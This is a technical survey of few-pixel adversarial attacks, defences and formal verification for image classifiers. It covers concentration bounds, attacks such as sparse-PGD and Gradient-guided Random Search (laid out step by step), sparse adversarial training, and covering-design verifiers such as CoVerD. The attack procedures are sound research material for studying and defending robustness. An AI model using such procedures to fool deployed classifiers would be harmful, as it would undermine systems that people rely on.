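Unless S is extremely rare, almost every input is within a small multiple of √n edits of a member of S. The bound holds for a set of any shape, and therefore for any classifier. Since every member of S is a valid input, the edits also stay within the domain's limits.

If a classifier of MNIST-sized images errs on 1% of inputs, then μ(S) = 0.01. For 99% of inputs to be within b edits of an error, exp(−b²/784) must be at most 0.0001, which requires b to be at least 85. A classifier that errs on only one input in a million is hardly any safer, since the required b rises only to 121.

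To see where the square root comes from, suppose that each of the 784 pixels is independently black or white with equal probability. The number of white pixels averages 392, with a standard deviation of only 14, half the square root of 784. Suppose also that the classifier errs only on the whitest 1% of images, those with at least 425 white pixels. About 99% of images have at least 360, so turning 65 black pixels white is enough to turn any of them into an error. Talagrand's bound is higher, at 85, because it holds for every set and every distribution with independent dimensions.

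The next table applies the bound to larger inputs, again assuming independent dimensions and errors on 1% of inputs. As the input grows, the number of edits rises but the share of dimensions edited falls.

| Input | Dimensions | Edits that reach an error from 99% of inputs | Share of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 85 | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 169 | 5.5% |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1,178 | 0.8% |

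These guarantees hold for any classifier, but attacks on trained networks usually need far fewer edits. DeepGame, for instance, changed about six pixels on average on MNIST. So even if real images met the assumptions, the bound would not explain why so few edits are enough in practice.

### Errors and changed answers

Mahloujifar and colleagues count an edited input as an error if the classifier's label differs from the edited input's own true label. If 85 edits really turn a 3 into an 8, the classifier makes an error if it keeps the label "3", but not if it switches to "8". A classifier that is never wrong has no errors to reach, so the argument does not apply to it.

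Talagrand's bound also applies to changing a classifier's answer. If a classifier labels 10% of all inputs "3", 74 edits per input are enough to give 99% of inputs that label. This holds even for a perfect classifier, in which case the edits must produce a genuine 3, so 74 edits can be enough to change what an input shows.

The calculation also shows that concentration can explain a change to a chosen answer as well as a change to some other answer, provided that the chosen answer is not extremely rare. Shamir and colleagues argue that it can explain only the second kind of change.

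Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a related result for the box [0,1]ⁿ that does not require independent dimensions. Instead, they limit how densely the inputs of a class can cluster. Let U be the highest density of a class, measured so that inputs spread evenly over the whole box have a density of 1. Suppose that the classifier assigns this class to less than half of the box. Then the share of the class's inputs that are already misclassified, or have an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, is at least

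1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

This version of the theorem comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original. If there are ten classes and each is spread evenly over a tenth of the box, U is 10, and a distance of 1 is enough for 93% of inputs. This holds for any number of dimensions, although the longest diagonal of the box grows with n and is 28 for MNIST. The corresponding ℓ∞ bound becomes useless in high dimensions. Shamir and colleagues report that Shafahi and colleagues also obtain an ℓ0 version, in which changing about √n pixels is enough.

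Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the ℓ2 result to changes that must reach a chosen answer. If every answer covers at least a tenth of the box, this requirement adds about 0.86 to the distance in the bound for any n.

### Can an attacker find the edits?

A proof that an error lies nearby does not show how to find it, and random edits rarely find it. In the black-and-white example, changing 65 random pixels of a typical image turns about as many white pixels black as black pixels white, so the number of white pixels hardly changes.

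*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) describes a search that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The search goes through the dimensions in order. At each one, it fills in the remaining numbers at random many times to estimate the probability that the completed input will be an error. It changes the current number if another value would raise this probability by at least a set amount, roughly 1/√n, or if the current value lowers it by that much.

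If μ is the error rate before the attack and ρ the rate after it, the search needs on average at most

(2/μ) × √(n × ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

edits. For n = 784, μ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, this is about 12,900, many times the number of dimensions, so in this case the guarantee is empty.

Part of the problem is that the fixed amount is about 0.036 for n = 784, so when the probability of an error is only 0.01, the search ignores even a value that reduces that probability to zero. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, use ratios instead, and change a number if this multiplies the probability by a large enough factor. The number of edits is then within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, and the running time is still polynomial. Their analysis of an idealised search, which uses the exact probabilities, implies an average of at most √(2n × ln(1/μ))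 edits, or 85 in the example. A real search has to estimate the probabilities, and stops if they become too small to estimate well.

Both searches treat the classifier as a black box, so they need no access to its weights. They do need random inputs from the right distribution and a way to check whether each trial input is an error. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for particular kinds of input, such as images or voice recordings.

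### Real images do not have independent dimensions

Talagrand's bound requires the pixels to be independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. Without independence, the bound can fail completely. Suppose every image is a single shade of grey, so all 784 pixels have the same value, and the task is to decide whether that value is above 0.5. A classifier that goes by the majority of the pixels is always right, and changing fewer than 392 pixels cannot alter its answer. If the pixels were independent and the two answers equally common, each answer would be within 65 edits of 99% of images.

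The grey images occupy only a line through the box, and most light images are far from most dark ones. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that robustness under ℓ2 requires data to occupy a small part of the domain. Suppose a classifier withstands all changes of size ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. Then, for at least one class, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs must lie in a set of volume at most C × exp(−nε), where C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class.

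Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies a set of small volume and these sets are far enough apart. Small volume alone is not enough, because two classes might occupy the same small set. The classifier assigns to each class everything within ε of that class's set, but they have no general method for constructing it. They point to human vision as evidence that natural images allow robust classification.

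Their result is compatible with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, because if a class occupies a tiny volume, its density U is very large and the theorem's guaranteed share of vulnerable inputs falls below zero. The terminology obscures this. Pal and colleagues call data in a small volume "concentrated", while "concentration of measure" refers to distributions in which almost every input is close to any sizeable set. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling data in a small volume "localized".

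Shamir and colleagues similarly note that natural images may be a tiny fraction of all the inputs that get a given answer. If these images lie far from every boundary, it does not matter that most inputs are near one. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure how concentrated real datasets are. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes how they use these measurements to estimate the robustness that a dataset allows.

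### Do larger images make attacks easier?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumptions and the prediction on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures. They shrank each image to several sizes to vary the number of dimensions while keeping the subject the same.

To estimate how much space a class occupies, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For the seed photographs, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and about 0.05 at 96 by 96. Thousands of these sides multiplied together make a tiny volume, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues then gives no information about changes of the size that attacks use. The true volumes may be larger, because the researchers made the 30,000 or so images they needed by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering only 300 original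 photographs of each kind of seed. New photographs would probably have varied more.

The data thus appear to violate the assumptions of the theory, but larger images were still easier to attack. The researchers trained 192 networks, some with defences, on images from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They measured the mean squared change per input value that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of correctly classified images. From the smallest images to the largest, this figure for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and more than 20 for generated pictures.

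The total change did not shrink as the images got larger. For the food photographs, the ℓ2 distance rose from about 2.0 for the smallest images to about 5.2 for the largest, which have 39 times as many numbers. The mean is probably a better guide to how visible a change is, because enlarging an altered image increases the ℓ2 distance but leaves the mean roughly the same. Still, if a fixed ℓ2 distance had been enough at every size, as the theory predicts for evenly spread classes, the mean would have fallen by a factor of 39.

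Forcing a chosen wrong answer took, on average across the possible targets, two to four times the mean squared change of an ordinary attack. All these attacks could slightly alter every number in the image, so the experiments do not test how many single-dimension edits are needed.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the last explanation by applying geometric inequalities, of the kind behind concentration results, to untrained networks with random weights.

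## How few pixels change the answer of a trained image classifier?

Researchers test how few pixels are enough by attacking trained networks and measuring robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack. A successful attack proves that a permitted edit can change the answer, but a better search might also succeed on images where the attack failed. Robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the share of images whose correct answer no permitted edit can change.

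A network's robust accuracy can be much lower against stronger attacks than against the one used to train it. Zhong and Liu tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on examples from an older attack called PGD₀. With edits of up to 20 pixels, its robust accuracy was 56.0% against PGD₀ but only 2.4% against a stronger set of attacks.

### From saliency maps to random search

One of the first few-pixel attacks, JSMA, chose what to change with a saliency map, an estimate of how strongly each input number affects each score. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel. Their search keeps a population of candidate edits, each a position and a colour, and replaces them with better ones. It changed the answer for 68% of the images in one version of the CIFAR-10 test set and 16% of ImageNet images. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the success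 rates were 23% to 35%, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023). *SparseFool* (2018) introduced a faster attack that treats the boundary between two answers as flat near the image. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), it changed an average of 0.21% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, or about 105 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, found that a random search could outperform all the attacks of the time that used the network's gradients, which measure how its scores respond to small input changes. Two attacks from 2024, σ-zero and sparse-PGD, use gradients again.

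### σ-zero: minimising the number of edits

Slopes are little help in minimising the number of changed dimensions directly. That number jumps by 1 as soon as a dimension changes at all, and is flat everywhere else. Cinà and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute in σ-zero, in which a change of δ in one dimension counts as

δ²/(δ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. σ-zero repeatedly adjusts the image to lower the sum of these counts plus a penalty that disappears once the answer changes. After each step, it undoes every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold rises while the image is adversarial, which removes more edits, and falls otherwise.

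On four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist other kinds of attack, the median number of dimensions that σ-zero changed ranged from 11 to 32, out of 3,072. On ImageNet, the median was 5 for an ordinary network and 3, 13 and 23 for three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The median of 3 may be lower than the ordinary network's only because networks trained to resist attacks often misclassify more unedited images, and each misclassified image counts as zero changes.

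### Sparse-PGD and sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-PGD changes at most t pixels, where t is fixed in advance. It stores a possible new colour and a score for every pixel, and applies the new colours only to the t pixels with the highest scores. Each step adjusts the colours and scores to increase the network's error. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

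Zhong and Liu tested these components on a network trained against ℓ1 attacks. A version that adjusted the choice of pixels directly left a robust accuracy of 58.0%. Using scores reduced this to 33.9%, and adding random restarts reduced it further to 18.1%.

Sparse-PGD has two versions. One adjusts only the colours of the chosen pixels, while the other adjusts the colours of all pixels at once. Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) runs both versions and Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

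The ensemble includes a random search, Sparse-RS, because slopes can be misleading, a problem called gradient masking. On a network that Zhong and Liu had trained on examples generated by sparse-PGD, each version of sparse-PGD left more than 81% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS left only 61.8%.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats all these attacks as searches over which pixels to change and what values to give them. Each search proposes edits and has a rule for accepting or rejecting them. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient, the list of slopes in every dimension, to propose edits and accepts all of them. Sparse-RS proposes random edits and accepts only those that improve on the current one.

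The paper introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses the gradient to make proposals but accepts them only if they lower the true margin. It works as follows:

1. Change t random pixels to random valid values.
2. Compute the margin and its gradient at the edited image.
3. Choose some edited pixels to restore and the same number of unedited pixels to change, with a preference for those where the gradient predicts the best result.
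4. Set each colour value of the newly chosen pixels to its upper or lower limit, whichever should lower the margin more according to the gradient.
5. Keep the new edit if the margin has fallen, and otherwise return to the previous one. Repeat from step 3 until the margin is negative or the steps run out.

At first GRS replaces up to 80% of the edited pixels at once. Later it replaces only one or two.

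### Why the gradient mispredicts large changes

The gradient predicts the effect of a change by multiplying the size of the change by the slope. Suppose the margin depends on one number z, which starts at 0, and equals 0.3 − 0.5z + z². The slope at z = 0 is −0.5. If z rises by 0.1, the predicted margin is 0.25 and the true margin is 0.26. If z rises by 1, the predicted margin is −0.2, which would change the answer, but the true margin is 0.8.

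The error can grow with the square of the change. If λ limits how fast the slopes can vary as the values of one colour pixel change, the error for that pixel is at most

λ/2 × (the sum of the squared changes in its three values),

and therefore at most 1.5λ. For a change of 1/255 in each value, the limit is 65,025 times smaller than for a change of 1. Gradients are therefore much more reliable for ℓ∞ attacks, which change every pixel slightly, than for attacks that change a few pixels completely.

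To test how reliable the gradient was, the GRS researchers stopped searches after about 1,000 steps and measured the correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing each further pixel. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects always rose and fell in proportion, and a correlation of 0 that they had no such relation.

| Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 |
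| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, two networks trained against sparse attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 |
| ImageNet, five networks | −0.21 to 0.04 |

On two of the ImageNet networks, changing the 0.1% of pixels that the gradient ranked best would actually have raised the margin on average. The gradient was better at predicting which edited pixels the search could safely restore. On the four ImageNet networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring pixels, but only 0.06 to 0.12 for changing new ones.

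GRS therefore follows the ranking for restoring edited pixels more closely than the ranking for changing new ones. The chance of choosing a pixel is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its predicted result beats the average. T is 4 for changing new pixels and 1 for restoring edited ones, so one extra standard deviation makes a new pixel 1.3 times as likely to be chosen and an edited pixel 2.7 times as likely. To avoid returning to the same few pixels, GRS also normally proposes each pixel only once until it accepts a new edit.

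### Why GRS sets values at the limits

If the gradient's prediction were exact, the best value for each colour would always be at one of its limits, as it is for a linear score. A pixel has three colour values, so it has eight combinations of limits, or corners. The corner picked using the gradient was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

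Even this modest advantage helps. In five CIFAR-10 tests of an earlier version of GRS, choosing corners at random instead left the classifier's answer unchanged on 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points more images. Spending a quarter of the steps on adjusting the values of pixels already chosen made no significant difference, though some images may still have a better edit with values between the limits.

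### Why accepting only improvements matters most

A search's acceptance rule can greatly affect how long it takes to succeed. Suppose, for simplicity, that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an edit of 20 pixels succeeds if it includes at least ten of them. If the gradient contains no information about which pixels are helpful and the search accepts every proposal, each set of pixels it tries has at most about one chance in 70 million of succeeding. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average, because it never replaces a helpful pixel with an unhelpful one.

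The same change to real attacks had a smaller but still very large effect. The next table shows robust accuracy after 10,000 steps.

| Images and network | Pixels | GRS | GRS accepting every proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 6.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 20 | 4.6% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 58.0% | 87.2% |
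| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 3.3% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 26.4% | 43.7% |

No other single change had nearly as large an effect. Allowing repeated proposals worsened the result by 4.0 points on the network trained against sparse attacks and by at most 2.0 points elsewhere. In the five CIFAR-10 tests, choosing pixels uniformly instead of by the gradient's rankings worsened the result by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

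### How many images survive

The main experiments used 1,000 or 2,000 test images for each network. The percentages are shares of all these images, so an image misclassified before any edit does not count as surviving. sAT and sTRADES are two ways of training a network on sparse-PGD's examples.

| Images and network | Pixels | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 5.7% | 6.0% |
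| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, five networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 20 | 5.2–8.9% | 3.1–8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, four networks trained against ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 4.7–13.7% | 6.4–11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, three convolutional networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 4.2–7.6% | 4.0–7.7% |
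| ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Ten pixels are about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 50 pixels are about 0.1% of an ImageNet photograph at the size used here. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 21.8% of images correctly after an earlier version of GRS changed three pixels in each.

GRS was significantly stronger than sAA in 8 of the 18 combinations of network and budget behind this table, and significantly weaker in one. It also took about a quarter of the time, at 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images compared with 527 to 699 for sAA. Unlike Sparse-RS, GRS requires access to the network's gradient.

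The two attacks miss different images. On the sTRADES network, 56.3% of images survived both attacks, fewer than survived either attack alone. Running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps reduced the figure to 55.3%.

How well σ-zero compares with other attacks depends on whether the budget counts pixels or individual input dimensions. With a budget of 20 pixels, it failed on 19% to 37% of images across the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, far more than GRS did. But when Cinà and colleagues set budgets in dimensions, it did better than sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons.

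### Resisting small changes everywhere

Training against ℓ∞ attacks trains a network to withstand small changes to every pixel, but does not guarantee that it can withstand a large change to one. For example, suppose a linear margin is 0.3 and depends on a single input number, with a weight of 9. Changing that number by 8/255 lowers the margin by at most 0.28, so no ℓ∞ attack of that size succeeds. But changing it by 0.04 can change the answer, and a pixel edit can often move it much further. Withstanding the ℓ∞ attack limits the sum of the weights' absolute values, but one dimension can still account for nearly all of that sum.

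Trained networks show some carry-over, but it shrinks as the budget grows. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one network of each kind. The figures for the trained networks at 5, 10 and 30 pixels come from the earlier version of GRS, which performs about as well as the later one on CIFAR-10.

| Trained against | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
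| No attacks | 6.0% | 0.1% | not tested | not tested |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 45.2% | 22.5% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 59.6% | 32.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| Sparse attacks (sAT) | 71.2% | 57.3% | 34.8% | 19.7% |

On ImageNet, training against ℓ∞ attacks hardly helped ResNet-50, a common network design, resist changes to a few pixels. A 20-pixel attack failed on 17.2% of images for the ordinary network, and on 20.3% and 16.9% for two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

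Training against ℓ1 attacks protects somewhat better against few-pixel changes than training against ℓ∞ attacks. In Zhong and Liu's tests with sAA and 20 pixels, about 17% of CIFAR-10 images survived on two ℓ1-trained networks, compared with 5% to 7% on four ℓ∞-trained ones. Zhong and Liu suggest this is because ℓ1 attacks also concentrate their changes on relatively few pixels. Conversely, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand a one-pixel attack.

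### Training on sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu create examples for sparse adversarial training by running 20 steps of sparse-PGD on every batch of training images. The attack can change up to 120 pixels per image during training, six times the limit used in testing, because this gave the best results. sAT trains the network only on the edited images, while sTRADES trains it to classify the original images correctly and to give similar outputs for the edited ones.

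The extra robustness comes with lower accuracy on unedited images. On CIFAR-10, the sAT network classifies 84.5% of them correctly and the sTRADES network 89.8%, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network of similar design.

Training with 20 attack steps per batch is slow, but training with only one can fail completely. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained a network with one step. It classified 77.5% of test images correctly without an attack and 90.4% after a one-step attack, but its robust accuracy against sAA was 0.0%. The network had learned to handle only the edits made by the one-step attack.

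For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, this failure usually happens because the changes are the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues therefore shrank the one-step edits to between 10% and 80% of their original size, but accuracy never fell below 69%. They concluded that the one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels.

They also found that sparse attacks make the training error unusually uneven. A tiny adjustment to the network can change which pixels are best to attack, so the direction training should take can change abruptly. By their measure of curvature, the error was more uneven with a budget of one pixel than with the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets.

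Their remedy smooths the error by spreading each training target's probability over several classes, instead of giving it all to one, and by combining results on original and edited images. With random noise also added to the training images, one-step training reached 63.0% robust accuracy against sAA in 50 minutes. The best 20-step method reached 65.5% in 5 hours and 22 minutes.

### Patches, shapes and missed edits

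Some attacks must change pixels in connected groups, as a sticker on a road sign would. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, cover the image with overlapping windows and penalise each window by

1 − exp(−s/(2σ²)),

where s is the sum of the squared changes in the window. The penalty is 0 for an unchanged window and approaches 1 for any changed window as σ shrinks, so the total approaches the number of changed windows. The attack succeeded on every image tested from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it has no fixed budget, so this does not show how few pixels would be enough.

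Zhong and Liu adapted sparse-PGD and sAA to rows, patches and other shapes. They also capped how far each colour value could move, to make the edits less visible. On an ordinary network for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, edits within a letter "A" covering 1,747 pixels left 2.0% of images correctly classified with a cap of 8/255. Edits within a circle of 208 pixels left 44.2% correctly classified with the same cap and 8.8% with a cap of 64/255. Edits to fewer pixels needed larger changes to each colour value to be as effective.

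Networks trained on edits to scattered pixels did worse against patches than networks trained on patches. With two 3 by 3 patches on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 46.7% for the sTRADES network and 72.3% for one trained on such patches. Zhong and Liu attribute the gap to the difficulty of resisting types of edit not used in training.

But two 3 by 3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so a budget of 20 pixels allows every such edit. When sAA could change any 20 pixels, it left 61.7% of images correctly classified on what appears to be the same network. It must therefore have missed successful edits for at least 15% of the images. The true robust accuracy for 20 pixels is at most 46.7%, well below the 58.0% that GRS found on its own selection of test images.

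The gap is even larger on ImageNet-100. A network trained with sAT still classified 61.2% of images correctly when sAA could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when sAA was restricted to two 10 by 10 patches, which contain at most 200 pixels. This may be because neighbouring pixels have a strong effect only when they change together, and a search that changes scattered pixels would rarely find those combinations.

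## Can every possible few-pixel edit be ruled out?

Attacks can miss successful edits, so only a proof can rule them all out. The proof has to cover every choice of pixels, and a 784-pixel MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five. The values that five chosen pixels can take form a box, and an ordinary verifier can examine a whole box at once. At 16 milliseconds per box, checking every set of five would take one processor more than 1,200 years, and checking every set of six would take about 130 times as long.

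A single box around the entire ℓ0 ball cannot be used to rule out every edit. Any pixel might be among the five edited, so the box must include every pixel's full range from 0 to 1, which makes it the whole domain. The domain contains images of all ten digits, so no useful classifier gives the same answer throughout it.

### Bounding the scores of a tiny network

Most verifiers that scale to larger networks use bound propagation, which works through a network layer by layer and computes limits on the value of each unit. Take a network with two inputs, z₁ and z₂, each between 0 and 1, and the margin

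1.2 − ReLU(2z₁ − 1) − ReLU(2z₂ − 1).

At the starting input (0.5, 0.5), both ReLU units output 0 and the margin is 1.2. Raising one input to 1 lowers the margin to 0.2, and raising both lowers it to −0.8. So no edit to a single dimension changes the answer, but editing both can.

To prove that one edit is harmless, a verifier first computes that 2z₁ − 1 can range from −1 to 1. ReLU's graph bends in this range, so the verifier replaces it with the straight line joining its two ends, which never lies below the graph. This line is z₁, because ReLU(2z₁ − 1) is 0 when z₁ is 0 and 1 when z₁ is 1. The same holds for z₂, so the margin is at least 1.2 − z₁ − z₂. This bound is linear, so the largest-contributions rule gives its lowest value for any edit budget.

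| Inputs that may change | Lower bound on the margin | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Either one, but not both | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Only z₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the middle row, the verifier fails to prove a true statement because the straight line gives the unedited unit an output of 0.5 instead of 0. If z₂ is specified as fixed, the verifier can use the exact value, and the proof succeeds. A second proof covers the case in which only z₂ changes. Naming the pixels that may change makes each proof easier but requires more proofs.

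Real networks have many such units, and the errors add up. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested bounds of this kind, which they call top-t bound propagation, on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. An exact verifier had already shown that no one-pixel edit changes the answer in 692 cases. The bounds alone proved only 230 of these. They proved 94 of 97 cases on a fully connected MNIST network, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer, and 136 of 376 on four convolutional MNIST networks, whose units each receive input from a small patch. They proved none of the 219 cases from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing.

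### Covering many sets with one proof

If a model's answer cannot change when 40 particular pixels vary freely, it also cannot change when only five of them vary. One proof for the 40 pixels therefore covers all 658,008 ways to choose five of them. Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen based Calzone, the verifier they introduced in 2023, on this observation. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Calzone works and improves on it.

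Calzone needs a collection of pixel sets, called blocks, such that every choice of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. A small example covers all pairs of seven pixels with seven blocks of three:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Each of the 21 pairs lies in exactly one block, so seven proofs can replace 21.

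Calzone gives each block to a box verifier, which lets all pixels in the block vary and keeps the others fixed. If the verifier cannot prove a block, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks and tries those. If {1,2,3} failed in the example, Calzone would try {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}.

A block that has shrunk to t pixels cannot be split further. If the box verifier still fails on it, Calzone passes it to an exact mixed-integer linear programming solver. The solver gives each ReLU unit whose sign is uncertain a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), so it doesn't need the straight-line approximation. It either proves the block robust or finds an adversarial example. This makes Calzone sound and complete, given enough time and a solver without rounding errors. But the number of on-off combinations can double with each uncertain unit, so Calzone uses the solver only as a last resort.

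Larger blocks mean fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. Calzone first tests 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels to measure how often the box verifier succeeds and how long it takes. It then calculates which sequence of block sizes should be fastest.

### Better covers from finite geometry

Nobody knows the smallest possible cover for most combinations of image size, block size and budget. On average, Calzone's covers had 4 times as many blocks as the best known lower limit for t = 4, and 8.4 times as many for t = 5.

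The seven-block example comes from finite geometry, which yields very efficient covers but only for certain numbers of points, and MNIST's 784 pixels are not among them. Shapira and colleagues' verifier, CoVerD, therefore starts with a geometric cover for more points than the image has pixels. It assigns the pixels to randomly chosen points and deletes all other points from the blocks. If only points 1 to 4 of the example represent pixels, the remaining blocks with at least two points are {1,2,3}, {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4}, which still cover all six pairs.

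One starting cover that CoVerD used has 1,508,598 points, with 88,741 in each block, and would take 124 gigabytes to store. After the deletions, its blocks contain about 46 pixels on average. CoVerD saves memory by generating the blocks one at a time and deleting the unused points immediately.

The deletions leave blocks of different sizes, which together contain more sets of pixels than equal blocks with the same average size, so a cover can need fewer blocks. For example, a block of 30 pixels and a block of 40 together contain 118,795 sets of four pixels, while two blocks of 35 contain 104,720. CoVerD's covers are on average 8% smaller for t = 4, and 15% smaller for t = 5, than the lower limit for covers whose blocks all have the average size.

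Shapira and colleagues also prove that the mean and variance of the block sizes do not depend on which points are deleted. CoVerD can therefore estimate how long each possible cover would take without constructing it. For one MNIST image and a budget of four pixels, it compared 50 covers, including these two:

| Average block size | Number of blocks | Success rate at that size | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
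| 34 pixels | 292,561 | 94% | 21 minutes |
| 41 pixels | 137,561 | 66% | 28 minutes |

CoVerD selected the cover with the smaller blocks. It ran the box verifier 659,326 times, including runs on blocks it had to split, and never needed the exact solver. The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and covered all 15.6 billion ways to choose four pixels.

On images where the answer could not change, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also proved some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes. Colour images were much harder. Even when only three pixels could change, a proof for a CIFAR-10 image took an average of 5.8 million runs of the box verifier and 1,934 runs of the exact solver. For five MNIST networks, the averages ranged from about 10,000 to 217,000 runs of the box verifier and were at most three runs of the exact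 solver.

### The convex hull of the ℓ0 ball

A box proof for a block of 34 pixels covers changes to all 34 at once, even if an edit may change only four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen avoided covering these extra changes by replacing the box with an ℓ0 ball inside each block.

The ℓ0 ball is not convex, but a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found an exact description of this hull. For each dimension, take the change from xᵢ to yᵢ as a share of the room available in that direction:

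share = |yᵢ − xᵢ| / (distance from xᵢ to the limit on that side).

The share is 0 if the number stays the same and 1 if it reaches its limit. They prove that the convex hull consists of all inputs in the box whose shares add up to at most t. For a colour pixel, only the largest of its three shares counts toward the total.

With x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) in [0,1]³ and a budget of one, the point (0.4, 0.5, 0.75) is outside the ℓ0 ball because it changes two coordinates, but it is halfway between two points in the ball. Its shares are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, 0 and 0.15/0.9 ≈ 0.17. They add up to about 0.42, which is less than the budget of one, so the point is in the convex hull.

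For one half of the proof, each member of the ball has at most t nonzero shares, none above 1, so its shares add up to at most t. The inputs in the box that satisfy this bound on the sum form a convex set, so that set also contains the hull.

For the other half, we only need to show that every corner of this convex set belongs to the ball, because a bounded convex set is the hull of its corners. A corner cannot lie midway between two other points of the set. If two shares were strictly between 0 and 1, we could raise either slightly and lower the other by the same amount, so the point would lie midway between two others. If only one share were strictly between 0 and 1, the total would not be a whole number, so it would be below t and that share could move slightly in both directions. So every share at a corner is 0 or 1, and at most t of them are 1.

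### Nearly equal volumes, very different bounds

Without the box's limits, the condition on the shares describes a polytope, a solid with flat sides. It resembles an ℓ1 ball but extends farther in directions where x has more room to move. For 784 dimensions and t = 5, only about one part in 10⁷³ of its volume lies outside the box, so it might seem safe to use the polytope in place of the hull.

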